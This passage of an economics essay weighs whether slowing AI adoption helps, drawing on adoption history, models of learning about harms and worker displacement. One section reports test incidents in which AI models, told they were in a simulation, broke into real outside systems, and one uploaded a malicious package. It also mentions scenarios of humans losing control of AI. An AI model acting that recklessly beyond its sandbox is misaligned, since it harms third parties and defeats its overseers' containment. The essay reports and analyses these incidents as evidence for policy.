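| Solar power | 1954 | 56 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Across all the technologies, the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each later year of invention, or by two thirds over a century. Solar power and electric cars are exceptions, so the recent fast adoption is mainly of digital technology. The 4G figure also makes adoption look faster than it was, because it counts everyone within reach of a signal, whether or not they use it, and because 4G was an upgrade to existing networks.

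An adoption lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, even though most people there may still not use it. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only about 53% as intensively as rich ones do. Much of the 45-year average lag therefore reflects how long poorer countries waited for technologies that richer countries already had. Nigeria, for example, waited 171 years for steamships, a delay that does not show careful adjustment to the technology.

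### Why factories took forty years to electrify

Electric motors spread slowly through factories even in the United States, which led the way. American factories first used them in about 1883. In 1900 the motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023). The share was just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

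Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how electric motors changed the factory floor. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which turned metal shafts that ran the length of each ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop work in the entire building. The first owners to buy electric motors put a motor where the engine had been. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive.

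Unit drive brought the largest gains, because machines no longer had to stand in rows beneath a shaft. Engineers could place them in the order the work was done, inside lighter, single-storey buildings, and could alter one department without stopping the rest. But an owner had to rebuild the factory to get these gains.

Replacing a working steam plant with an electric one could lose money. Suppose the steam plant costs $100 a day to run, while an electric plant would cost $75 a day to run plus $40 a day to repay its construction cost. The owner saves $15 a day by keeping the steam plant until it wears out. A newcomer who would have to pay $40 a day to build either kind should choose electricity, at $115 a day instead of $140. When most factories already exist, the better technology can spread only about as fast as old factories wear out or new ones are built.

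Other obstacles added to the delay. Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper in real terms only from about 1914. David notes that engineers and factory architects had to work out the details for many kinds of plant, and few of them had any experience at first. By the early 1920s, after war and then legislation had ended mass immigration from Europe, industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before, which made saving labour more valuable. Manufacturing output relative to the labour and capital used grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

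Nobody planned how fast factories bought electric motors. State regulators influenced the price of electricity and Congress restricted immigration, but neither was trying to control that pace.

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did set its own timetable, and its transition took even longer. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces how the company replaced the operators who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Automatic switching dates from 1889. AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in 1978. The company had money and expertise, and it made its own equipment. But connecting calls affected nearly everything else it did, including pricing and billing, so it had to change those activities too. In small towns, automatic equipment was not worth its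 cost until the equipment improved or the town grew.

Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with hybrid corn, vaccines and antibiotics, which spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without reorganising their work. The amount of reorganisation a technology requires may therefore be a better predictor of how quickly it spreads than its importance. AT&T's plan was also meant to control costs, and the company did not slow down to give its operators time to find other jobs.

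### Slowing down on purpose

Governments have also slowed technologies deliberately, and not only drugs, crops and nuclear plants. Britain's Parliament held back road vehicles for more than thirty years. The Locomotive Act of 1861 limited steam-powered vehicles to 10 miles an hour, or 5 in towns. An Act of 1865 cut these limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead carrying a red flag. Legislators were thinking of heavy steam engines, which damaged roads and frightened horses, but the law later applied to petrol cars too. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878. In 1896 it freed light vehicles from most of the rules and raised their limit to 14 miles an hour.

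The Acts certainly kept vehicles slow. Critics also blame them for Britain's late start in making cars, but that link is harder to establish. The petrol car was only about ten years old when Parliament relaxed the law, and by 1913 Britain was building more cars than any other European country except France.

A more serious criticism is that Britain did little with the extra time. It had no compulsory driving test until 1935, and more than 7,300 people died on its roads in 1934. Nobody in 1865 could have written good rules for the motor car, but a speed limit does not produce them by itself. Thirty years of traffic at walking pace gave officials little experience of anything faster.

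The recombinant DNA moratorium was far shorter, and scientists imposed it on themselves. In the early 1970s, researchers learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Some feared that a laboratory microbe might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance, and inserting DNA from animal viruses. The group had no legal power, yet researchers appear to have complied.

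In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

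The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the scientists used that time to agree on safety rules. Whether they prevented a disaster is much less clear, because the danger may never have been great. They also had an easier task than AI companies do. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the researchers had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. Most people who train frontier models also work for companies, and a seven-month halt would hurt those companies far more than it hurt the biologists.

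### Whether gradual change protected workers

People who want AI to spread gradually usually hope this will give workers time to adjust. Workers in early industrial Britain had decades to adjust to steam power. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but Nicholas Crafts estimated in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004) that steam contributed little to national productivity growth until after 1830.

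Most workers gained very little during those decades. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen argues that the new industries needed a lot of capital, which was scarce, so its owners took most of the gains. They reinvested much of this income, and once capital was plentiful, wages could catch up.

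Other economic historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark's wage series shows more improvement before 1840. Rapid population growth and the Napoleonic Wars also affected living standards. But if Allen is roughly right, wages lagged for longer than most people's working lives. The power loom took decades to displace Britain's cotton handloom weavers, and their earnings fell by more than half in the meantime.

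American telephone operators did better as a group, although many of those already in the job did worse. In 1920 operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs for young American women. AT&T automated cities at different times, which let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare women in cities that had switched to dial telephones with women in cities that had not yet switched. They used census records from 1910 to 1940, and drew on family trees that genealogists had posted online to follow individual women who had changed their names on marriage.

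After a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80%. But the employment rate of young women entering the labour market did not fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and others took lower-paid jobs such as serving food. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages for young women dropped significantly.

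Women who were already operators fared worse. Ten years later, they were about 9 percentage points less likely (14 for those over 25) to be telephone company operators than expected from the comparison with other cities. They were also less likely to be working at all, and those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. The US Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators at the time. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and for lower pay.

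Dial service spread gradually across the country, reaching 32% of AT&T's telephones in 1930 and 60% in 1940, but the change was sudden for operators. The company spent two or three years preparing an exchange, then switched it over in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, changed in March 1939. A young woman in Lowell had fourteen more years to choose another career, but the delay didn't help an operator in Lawrence. Adoption can therefore be slow on average without giving the people most exposed any extra time.

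### How fast AI is spreading

AI has reached individual users faster than personal computers or the internet did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming report in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 54.6% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI, which produces text, images or code, by August 2025, less than three years after the release of ChatGPT. The comparable shares were about 20% for personal computers, three years after the first mass-market model, and about 30% for the internet. The comparison depends on counting from ChatGPT's release rather than from the much older research behind it, but the first mass-market computer also followed decades of research.

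Businesses have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau found that fewer than 4% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in the autumn of 2023, and about 10% did two years later. The bureau later began asking about AI use in any business function, and by that measure about 18% of firms used it at the start of 2026. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Among large firms, the share was 55%.

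Rich countries also lead in adopting AI, as they did with earlier technologies. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the global North were using generative AI, compared with 14% in the global South.

None of these numbers measures how much people rely on AI. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes in slides for a World Bank conference that when 40% of American adults used generative AI, they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. If it saves a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity rises by less than 1%. Bick and his colleagues put the share at 5.7% of hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% nine months earlier. On the same assumption, the gain would be about 1.4%.

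However, hours of use are becoming a less reliable guide. They made sense when people typed questions to a chatbot, but an AI agent can work for hours while its user does something else, and surveys of how long people spend using AI will miss most of that work. The frontier companies' rapid revenue growth suggests heavier use than the surveys do.

### Whether AI will spread slowly anyway

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* sets out the four stages in their account: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people begin using them, and then organisations, laws and customs change to suit them. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later stages also limit how fast the earlier ones can move. Narayanan argues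 that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work. A company can't get that experience until customers trust its product enough to use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason.

Medicine seems to fit this account. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but employs 55% more radiologists than it did in 2016. This is better evidence about jobs than about speed, since adopting 250 models in under ten years is not slow. It does show that a machine can take over many of a profession's tasks without replacing the profession.

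If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the obstacles that delayed unit drive will delay AI too. Governments would then have little need to slow adoption, and could use the time to deal with problems as they appear.

There are good reasons to doubt that the delay will be as long for AI. Factory owners kept their steam plants because replacing them cost so much. Most office workers already have the computer and internet connection they need to use AI, and AI companies are paying for the expensive equipment in data centers. A firm can try a new model for a monthly fee, and when the supplier improves it, every customer can have the better version the same day. Much of the slowness in Comin and Hobijn's data comes from ships, railways and power lines, which someone had to build in each country.

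AI can also do part of the reorganising. The factory owners David describes had to wait for a generation of architects and engineers to learn unit drive. A firm adopting AI can have the model write the software that connects it to the company's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. AT&T's difficulty was that one task depended on so many others. An agent that can also handle the surrounding tasks reduces this obstacle, though medical licensing rules and legal liability for its mistakes would remain. I therefore expect adoption to be much faster in software and marketing than in hospitals, and fastest in new firms that have no old way of working to protect.

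AI companies are the extreme case of fast adoption. They understand the technology, face few outside rules on internal use, and can put a new model to work as soon as training ends. METR's findings suggest that adoption is already deep at Anthropic, while most American firms still report not using AI. Slow adoption elsewhere would not slow the AI companies. It also would not have stopped the swarm of OpenAI agents, because its victims did not have to adopt anything to be harmed.

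## Whether waiting reveals the dangers

Slowing adoption makes sense if people use the extra time to learn something they can act on. Britain's red flag laws held back motor vehicles for thirty years, but officials learned little about motor traffic in that time. Doctors discovered that practolol damaged patients' eyes only because British patients were already taking it. Some economic models of AI assume that people learn about dangers by waiting, and others assume that they learn by using the technology. Economists' advice differs mostly because of this assumption.

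Waiting is a kind of insurance if a technology's dangers become known with time. But people may discover some harms only by using the technology, and a country that delays adoption may learn nothing about them. The stakes are highest when society cannot reverse the adoption after it learns of the harm.

### When the news comes with time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, all using an old technology. Each can switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, but nobody knows whether it will. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of these sectors can then go back to the old technology, but the rest can't and suffer the damage forever.

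A planner who cares about everyone decides when each sector should switch, and becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without a disaster. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that it would take 20 years on average to arrive. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 contain a disaster, and in about 13 of those it will have struck within 20 years. If nothing has happened by then, about 7 of the remaining 87 futures still contain a disaster, so the planner's estimate of the risk has fallen to 8%.

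A sector should switch once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. Take the new technology's output in a year as 1, and let R be the old technology's output on that scale. The gain is then 1 − R, and the expected loss is

μλη × [R/(ρ − h) + (δ − 1)/(ρ − g)].

Here μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that a sector could not switch back. The square brackets hold the loss to a sector that is stuck. It gives up all the future output of the old technology, and it suffers damage δ, which exceeds what the new technology produces. The discount rate ρ converts future years into present value, and g and h are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. Rearranging gives a damage threshold:

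L = 1 + (ρ − g) × [(1 − R)/(μλη) − R/(ρ − h)].

Sectors with damage below L should switch, and the others should wait.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the discount rate is 4%, the old technology grows 2% a year, and half the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster. Damage is spread evenly across sectors, from one to five times a sector's output. Suppose the new technology grows 2.6% a year and 30 years have passed without a disaster. It now produces about 20% more than the old one, so the gain from switching is 0.165. A sector with damage of twice its output should switch, because its expected loss is 0.150. If the damage is three times output, the expected loss rises to 0.244 and the sector should wait.

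The same calculation for all sectors gives these shares:

| Years without a disaster | Belief in disaster | Adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, full adoption comes in year 43 in the slower case and year 59 in the faster one.

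Caution about the disaster explains only part of this delay. The two technologies in the example start out equally productive, so at first a sector gains almost nothing by switching. If the new technology started out 25% better, adoption in the slower case would begin at once and finish in year 34. The speed of learning matters even more. If a disaster would take five years to arrive on average rather than 20, adoption in the slower case would finish after about 21 years.

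### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology leads at first, but from about year 22 it should spread more slowly than the other. Damage grows with the technology's capability, so a sector stuck with a fast-growing technology faces fast-growing harm. At 2.6% growth, damage that starts at 1 a year and continues forever has a present value of 1/0.014, or 71. At 3.8% growth, it is 1/0.002, or 500. A permanent mistake therefore does about seven times as much damage with the faster-growing technology, while a few years of delay sacrifices only a small part of a very large future gain.

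This result depends heavily on the assumption that a stuck sector can never escape. If it could escape after 20 years, the two present values would be about 17 and 20, and the faster technology should spread sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that faster growth justifies faster adoption where damage is smaller than the new technology's output. The case for waiting because progress is fast is therefore strongest for harms that are both huge and permanent.

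The example also gives little support to short pauses. In it, 90 days without a disaster lower the planner's belief from 20% to 19.8%, and six months lower it to 19.6%. So short a period without a disaster provides almost no evidence, so a waiting period like the one Amodei proposes has to be justified by what evaluators do during it.

Even a long period without signs of danger may reveal less about AI than the model assumes, because the model's planner learns about a single technology whose nature never changes. AI companies replace their systems every few months, and a safe year with one system is weak evidence about a much more capable successor.

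### Firms switch too early

A firm counts the damage it will suffer itself and ignores much of the damage to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting a firm's own damage at the square root of society's, so a firm in a sector with damage of 4 acts as if the damage were 2. With 2.6% growth, about 92% of sectors would have switched to the new technology by year 30, although the best share for society at that point is 29%.

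A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector. For the firm just described, the right rate would start at 71% of its output and fall to 12% after 40 quiet years. A single rate for all sectors would slow adoption but could not change which sectors adopt it first. That is a problem if the most harmful uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media platform.

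Acemoglu and Lensman's alternative is a version of the regulatory sandbox in which the government lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. This requires only a rough ranking of sectors by potential harm. The European Union's AI Act already attempts such a ranking when it classes uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement as high-risk.

### When the news comes only from use

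In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner learns about the dangers just as fast if nobody adopts the technology. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they leave learning through adoption for later work. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls their assumption "lab learning" and instead assumes that harms surface only through use, with the chance of detecting a real harm equal to the share of the economy that adopts.

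Suppose a technology can be adopted over two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but the technology has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. A planner multiplies second-period results by 0.9. If a share x is adopted in the first period, the expected value in that period is x × (1 − 0.3 × 3), or 0.1x.

What happens next depends on whether anyone has found a harm. If not, everyone adopts. With probability 0.7 the technology is safe and yields 1. With probability 0.3 × (1 − x) it is harmful but nobody has noticed, and it yields 1 − 3 = −2. If people have found the harm and adoption is reversible, they stop and get 0. The expected total is

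0.1x + 0.9 × [0.7 − 0.6(1 − x)] = 0.09 + 0.64x.

This rises all the way to x = 1, so everyone should adopt at once. Full adoption is worth 0.73, against 0.09 for waiting.

If adoption is irreversible, the planner who finds a harm is stuck with the share x that has already adopted. This happens with probability 0.3x and costs 2x, so the total becomes

0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x².

The best share is now 0.64/1.08, or about 59%, and its value is 0.28. The planner adopts enough to have a fair chance of finding the harm, and protects the rest of the economy from it until the result is known.

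| Chance that the technology is harmful | Best first-period adoption if reversible | Best first-period adoption if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 40% | 100% | None |
| 50% | None | None |

With a 35% or 40% chance of harm, the planner expects to lose from first-period adoption. Full adoption is still right if it is reversible, because what people learn is worth more than the loss. The limit in the reversible case is about 49%. Gans's January 2024 draft has formulas that would put this limit at 90% and the 59% share at 77%, but neither follows from the draft's own objective function, and the first looks like a sign error. The 2025 published version still concludes that learning by use generally favours faster adoption, especially where adoption is reversible.

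The same numbers show how good a laboratory must be to justify waiting. Suppose nobody adopts in the first period and researchers have a probability p of finding a real harm during it. Waiting is then worth 0.09 + 0.54p, which beats irreversible adoption at 59% if p is above about 35%. The dispute between the two models therefore depends on how often testing catches the harms that use would later reveal, which people could try to measure.

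Gans doubts that testing AI before deployment would catch enough of its harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without deployment. In a laboratory, researchers can measure how a model affects the person using it, but they struggle to measure what happens when everyone changes their behaviour in response. For example, a trial with a few hundred students might show whether AI helps them write better essays, but not what schools would do once teachers no longer trusted essays.

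Gans assumes that half the economy must adopt the technology before people have an even chance of noticing a harm, which is also extreme. Early users probably reveal more than later ones. If the chance of detection were the square root of the share that adopts, the best irreversible share would fall from 59% to about 41%. A harm that a few thousand users could expose would need only a small trial to detect. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends running small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage, instead of pausing development.

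### Testing on a few before releasing to all

Most proposals for regulating AI products fall between full release and a full wait. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask when a company should first try an AI model on a limited group, which they call beta testing. In their theoretical model, each additional tester raises the chance of learning something, but by less than the one before. If the expected harm is small relative to the benefit, the regulator should allow immediate release. Otherwise it should set a maximum number of testers, review the results, then approve the AI model or order its withdrawal.

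An unregulated developer also tests, but on too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to others and tends to be more optimistic than the public. Making it pay for actual harm would solve the problem if it agreed with society about the risk. But suppose a release is worth 100, society expects harm of 150, and the developer expects 60. The developer expects to make 40 after paying for the harm, so it releases the product even though society expects to lose 50.

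A tax in advance avoids part of this problem. Once the test results are in, a regulator can tax away all the revenue of a product it judges harmful, and no developer will sell it. But a tax is a poor way to control the size of the test. A developer decides how many testers to recruit by comparing what it hopes to gain later with what the test costs now. On one plausible setting of the model, the number of testers rises with the square of the ratio of expected gain to cost, so a developer who overestimates that ratio by 40% will run a test almost twice as large. The regulator cannot observe this optimism, and developers would understate it if asked, in order to pay less. A single tax rate therefore produces tests of many sizes, while a cap produces the right one. A tax that confiscated all revenue from users above the permitted number would also work, because it would act as a cap.

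Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced a sandbox where firms try new products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have followed. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes too. Guerreiro and colleagues also point to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people thought no firm would do this voluntarily.

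Their treatment of irreversible release is less satisfying. They assume that if nobody can withdraw the product later, the regulator must approve or forbid it at the start, and testing has no value. In Gans's model, the planner does better by adopting the technology in part and stopping there if the news is bad. A trial on 10,000 people can therefore be worth running even if its effects on them can never be reversed.

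In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning from scaling up a technology with learning from the passage of time. Some evidence requires both, as when a side effect takes years to appear in people who are already using a product. They find that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence comes in.

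The company remains free to go slower than the cap, and the regulator should not discourage it. In the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, so if it holds back, it probably has a good reason. The cap is also the only policy of this strength that the regulator would still want to enforce later, whatever happened in the meantime. Amodei's waiting period would come close to such a cap if the agency lengthened or ended each wait according to what the evaluators found. It would be cruder if every wait lasted 60 days regardless of the findings.

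Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say how high the cap should be. But they think the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because more powerful models had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, just before several companies disclosed what their models had done during tests.

### The break-ins during testing

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic was testing the models' cybersecurity skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings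 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

On one reading, these incidents support the case for lab learning. The companies found a dangerous tendency in tests, without waiting for millions of customers to encounter it, and could start looking for remedies. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman's view that the only way to address such risks is to "ship product and learn", but the companies did not have to ship a product to discover this tendency.

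Yet laboratories are better at measuring dangers that someone has already imagined, and the most useful lesson came from an accident. In a properly sealed test, breaking into the target would have counted as success at the assigned task, and the model would have had no real surroundings to misjudge. Because this test was not properly sealed, researchers learned how Claude treats signs that its surroundings are real. They can now build such signs into their tests, but only because they know to look for them.

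The incidents also undermine the adoption models' shared assumption that a technology does no harm until someone adopts it. Claude entered the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part in a trial, and a rule delaying the models' release would not have protected those companies. Testing a frontier model is itself risky, so a regulator who requires more testing should also check that the test environment is sealed.

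### What people could take back

Whether AI adoption is reversible depends partly on how a company releases a model. A company can withdraw a model hosted on its own servers in an afternoon, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no regulator can recall them all. Even if both releases reached the same number of people, Gans's model, with the illustrative numbers used above, would justify full adoption of the hosted version and only 59% adoption of the published one. A government that wanted to learn from use could therefore allow hosted access early and delay publication of the weights until it had seen the results. The malicious package falls in between, since a repository can delete it but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

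Withdrawing a model is much harder once people have organised their work around it. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning. Businesses face a milder version. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) finds that rapid progress makes AI more valuable without necessarily making it wise to commit to today's systems. A firm may do best to run limited pilots whose lessons will carry over to the next generation of models, and to put off choices that would be expensive to reverse. The reasons for doing so are commercial, but a firm that can change its systems easily can also respond more quickly if a danger comes to light.

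Some harms are slow to appear and hard to reverse. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes workers more productive straight away but may slow the growth of their skills. The economy can end up with a highly skilled group alongside an "underclass" that depends entirely on AI. This is a theoretical result, and nobody yet knows how large the effect is. If it is real, a three-month trial would record only the higher productivity. Neither waiting nor rapid adoption would expose the problem quickly. The most informative policy would be to let some schools and employers use AI heavily for years while comparable ones did not, and measure both throughout.

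Biological weapons and loss of control pose the opposite problem, because the first clear evidence from use could be a catastrophe. Reversing a deployment afterward would not help the people killed. For these dangers, even weak laboratory evidence is better than waiting for harm, which is why governments accept long trials for vaccines but not for spreadsheets. Gans's argument holds best for harms that are spread across society and that people can survive and correct. Those harms are also the most closely tied to adoption, while the gravest can arise when a company is still training or testing a model.

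### Waiting as time for research

When a danger is too severe to learn about by letting it happen, the value of waiting depends on what researchers do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates two sources of risk. One grows with every month that a capable model is running, and the other with every step to a more capable model. A company that spreads the same steps over more months increases the first risk and leaves the second unchanged. Slowing down therefore reduces the total danger only if safety research makes the later models safer.

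The main figures in Gan's scenario come from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the final stretch of development takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. To keep the risk from the most capable model below roughly 1% a month, safety research must cut it by a factor of 57, which takes about 17 months with every chip devoted to safety. If the company stopped advancing, a rival would need about a year to catch up, so this stretch can take at most 30 months. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, even 30 months devoted entirely to it would be too short.

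In this model, it is best to learn first and develop afterwards. Computing power quadruples during a year's delay, so a company that starts a year late can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put much of the rest into safety. If research is only just productive enough for this plan to meet both limits, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

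These figures rest on forecasters' judgments, and no one has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Bostrom's case for a late pause also depends on this unknown, though he expects research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists, which would favour stopping later than Gan's plan does. If the embedded evaluators recorded how often each new safety method prevented a known failure, such as the reckless break-ins, a regulator would have some basis for deciding whether another three months were worth it.

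### One planner or many

All these models give the decision to a single planner or regulator, who both gains from the learning and bears the harm. With many governments, each would prefer to let another country's citizens discover the harms. Waiting works well for a country when another goes first. American patients avoided practolol's side effects because British patients had already suffered them.

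If an international regime slowed adoption everywhere, places could no longer learn from those that adopted earlier. To replace that source of knowledge, the regime would have to deliberately let some places go first and share what they found. It would be easy to find volunteers to try a hospital scheduling system, because its mistakes stay local. But a place that went first with a model that could break into computers on another continent would impose the risk on countries that had chosen to wait.

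## Whether slower adoption helps displaced workers

Slower adoption might help workers even if it reveals nothing new about AI's dangers. Jamie Dimon made this case at Davos in January 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. AI may one day drive America's two million commercial trucks, which Dimon thinks would save lives and cut emissions. He would still phase the change in, because he would expect civil unrest if all the drivers went from earning $150,000 a year to jobs paying $25,000. He said JPMorgan would accept a ban on mass layoffs if society needed one, though he preferred local incentives for retraining.

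Dimon has the number of drivers right, but not their pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 2,062,040 drivers of heavy trucks, who earned $59,710 on average in May 2025. That average leaves out overtime and the self-employed, so some drivers earn much more, but $150,000 is far from typical. The likely fall in pay is also smaller than the 83% in Dimon's example. Light truck drivers average $48,770, people who move freight by hand $42,260, and fast food workers $32,150. A trucker on the average wage who had to take one of these jobs would lose 18% to 46% of their pay. Most households would still struggle with a cut of that size.

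If automation were phased in over about six and a half years, trucking firms could halve the number of drivers without laying anyone off, by not hiring new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers* projects about 237,600 openings a year until 2034, but growth of only 89,300 jobs over the decade. Nearly all the openings therefore replace drivers who retire or change occupation, about a tenth of the workforce each year. The phase-in would probably have to be slower than this, because drivers would be less willing to quit as other driving jobs disappeared.

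There is good evidence that losing a job costs more when many other people are losing theirs. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter studied American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next two decades, the men lost about 1.4 years' worth of their old earnings if unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8%. Spreading layoffs out could therefore reduce the damage from each one, even if the total number stayed the same.

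Jensen Huang was more optimistic at the same meeting. "Jobs, jobs, jobs," he told the audience, according to Reuters, predicting more work and higher pay for plumbers, electricians and steelworkers. He also argued that AI takes over tasks, while the purpose of a job remains. His example, in NVIDIA's account of the session, *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*, was that nurses spend nearly half their time on paperwork, and that if AI did it, hospitals would perform better and hire more nurses. The same account gives the US shortage as roughly 5 million nurses, which cannot be right because the country employs only 3.4 million registered nurses.

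Huang's forecast for the skilled trades is more plausible, but the jobs he predicts would not solve the truckers' problem. He told Britain's Channel 4 News that building AI data centers and factories would take hundreds of thousands of electricians, plumbers and carpenters, Fortune (2026) reports. That would be a large increase for trades that now employ 757,220 electricians and 670,090 carpenters, but it is far fewer than two million jobs. Construction and extraction workers average $65,360, more than truckers do, but newcomers often start as helpers, and a plumber's helper averages $43,730. A trucker who retrained and started at that wage would take a pay cut of more than a quarter before eventually earning more than in trucking.

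### Why firms may automate too fast

A trucker in this position would like to borrow. Suppose the helper's wage lasts four years, after which the trucker earns $65,360. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, an extra dollar now is worth about 1.5 times as much to the trucker as an extra dollar later, so the trucker would be willing to borrow $1,000 today and repay almost $1,500 in four years. A bank lending at 2% interest would need only $1,082 back, but few banks lend against the future wages of someone who has just lost a job.

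Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that firms automate faster than they would if they counted how badly displaced workers need money early on. Suppose that installing fewer machines this year would leave a displaced trucker $1,000 better off now but $1,200 worse off in four years, because the economy would be less productive by then. The trucker gains from the delay because the money is needed more now. But firms compare present and future income using the market interest rate. At 2%, the later loss is worth $1,109 today, which is more than the $1,000 gain, so firms count the delay as a net loss.

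Beraja and Zorzi's argument for slowing automation does not depend on valuing equality. They choose the weights in their calculation to remove any reason to redistribute money from rich to poor, and the government still wants to slow automation. In the simplest version of their theory, a tax on automation combined with labour market programmes makes displaced workers better off and leaves everyone else no worse off.

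### How large the gain would be

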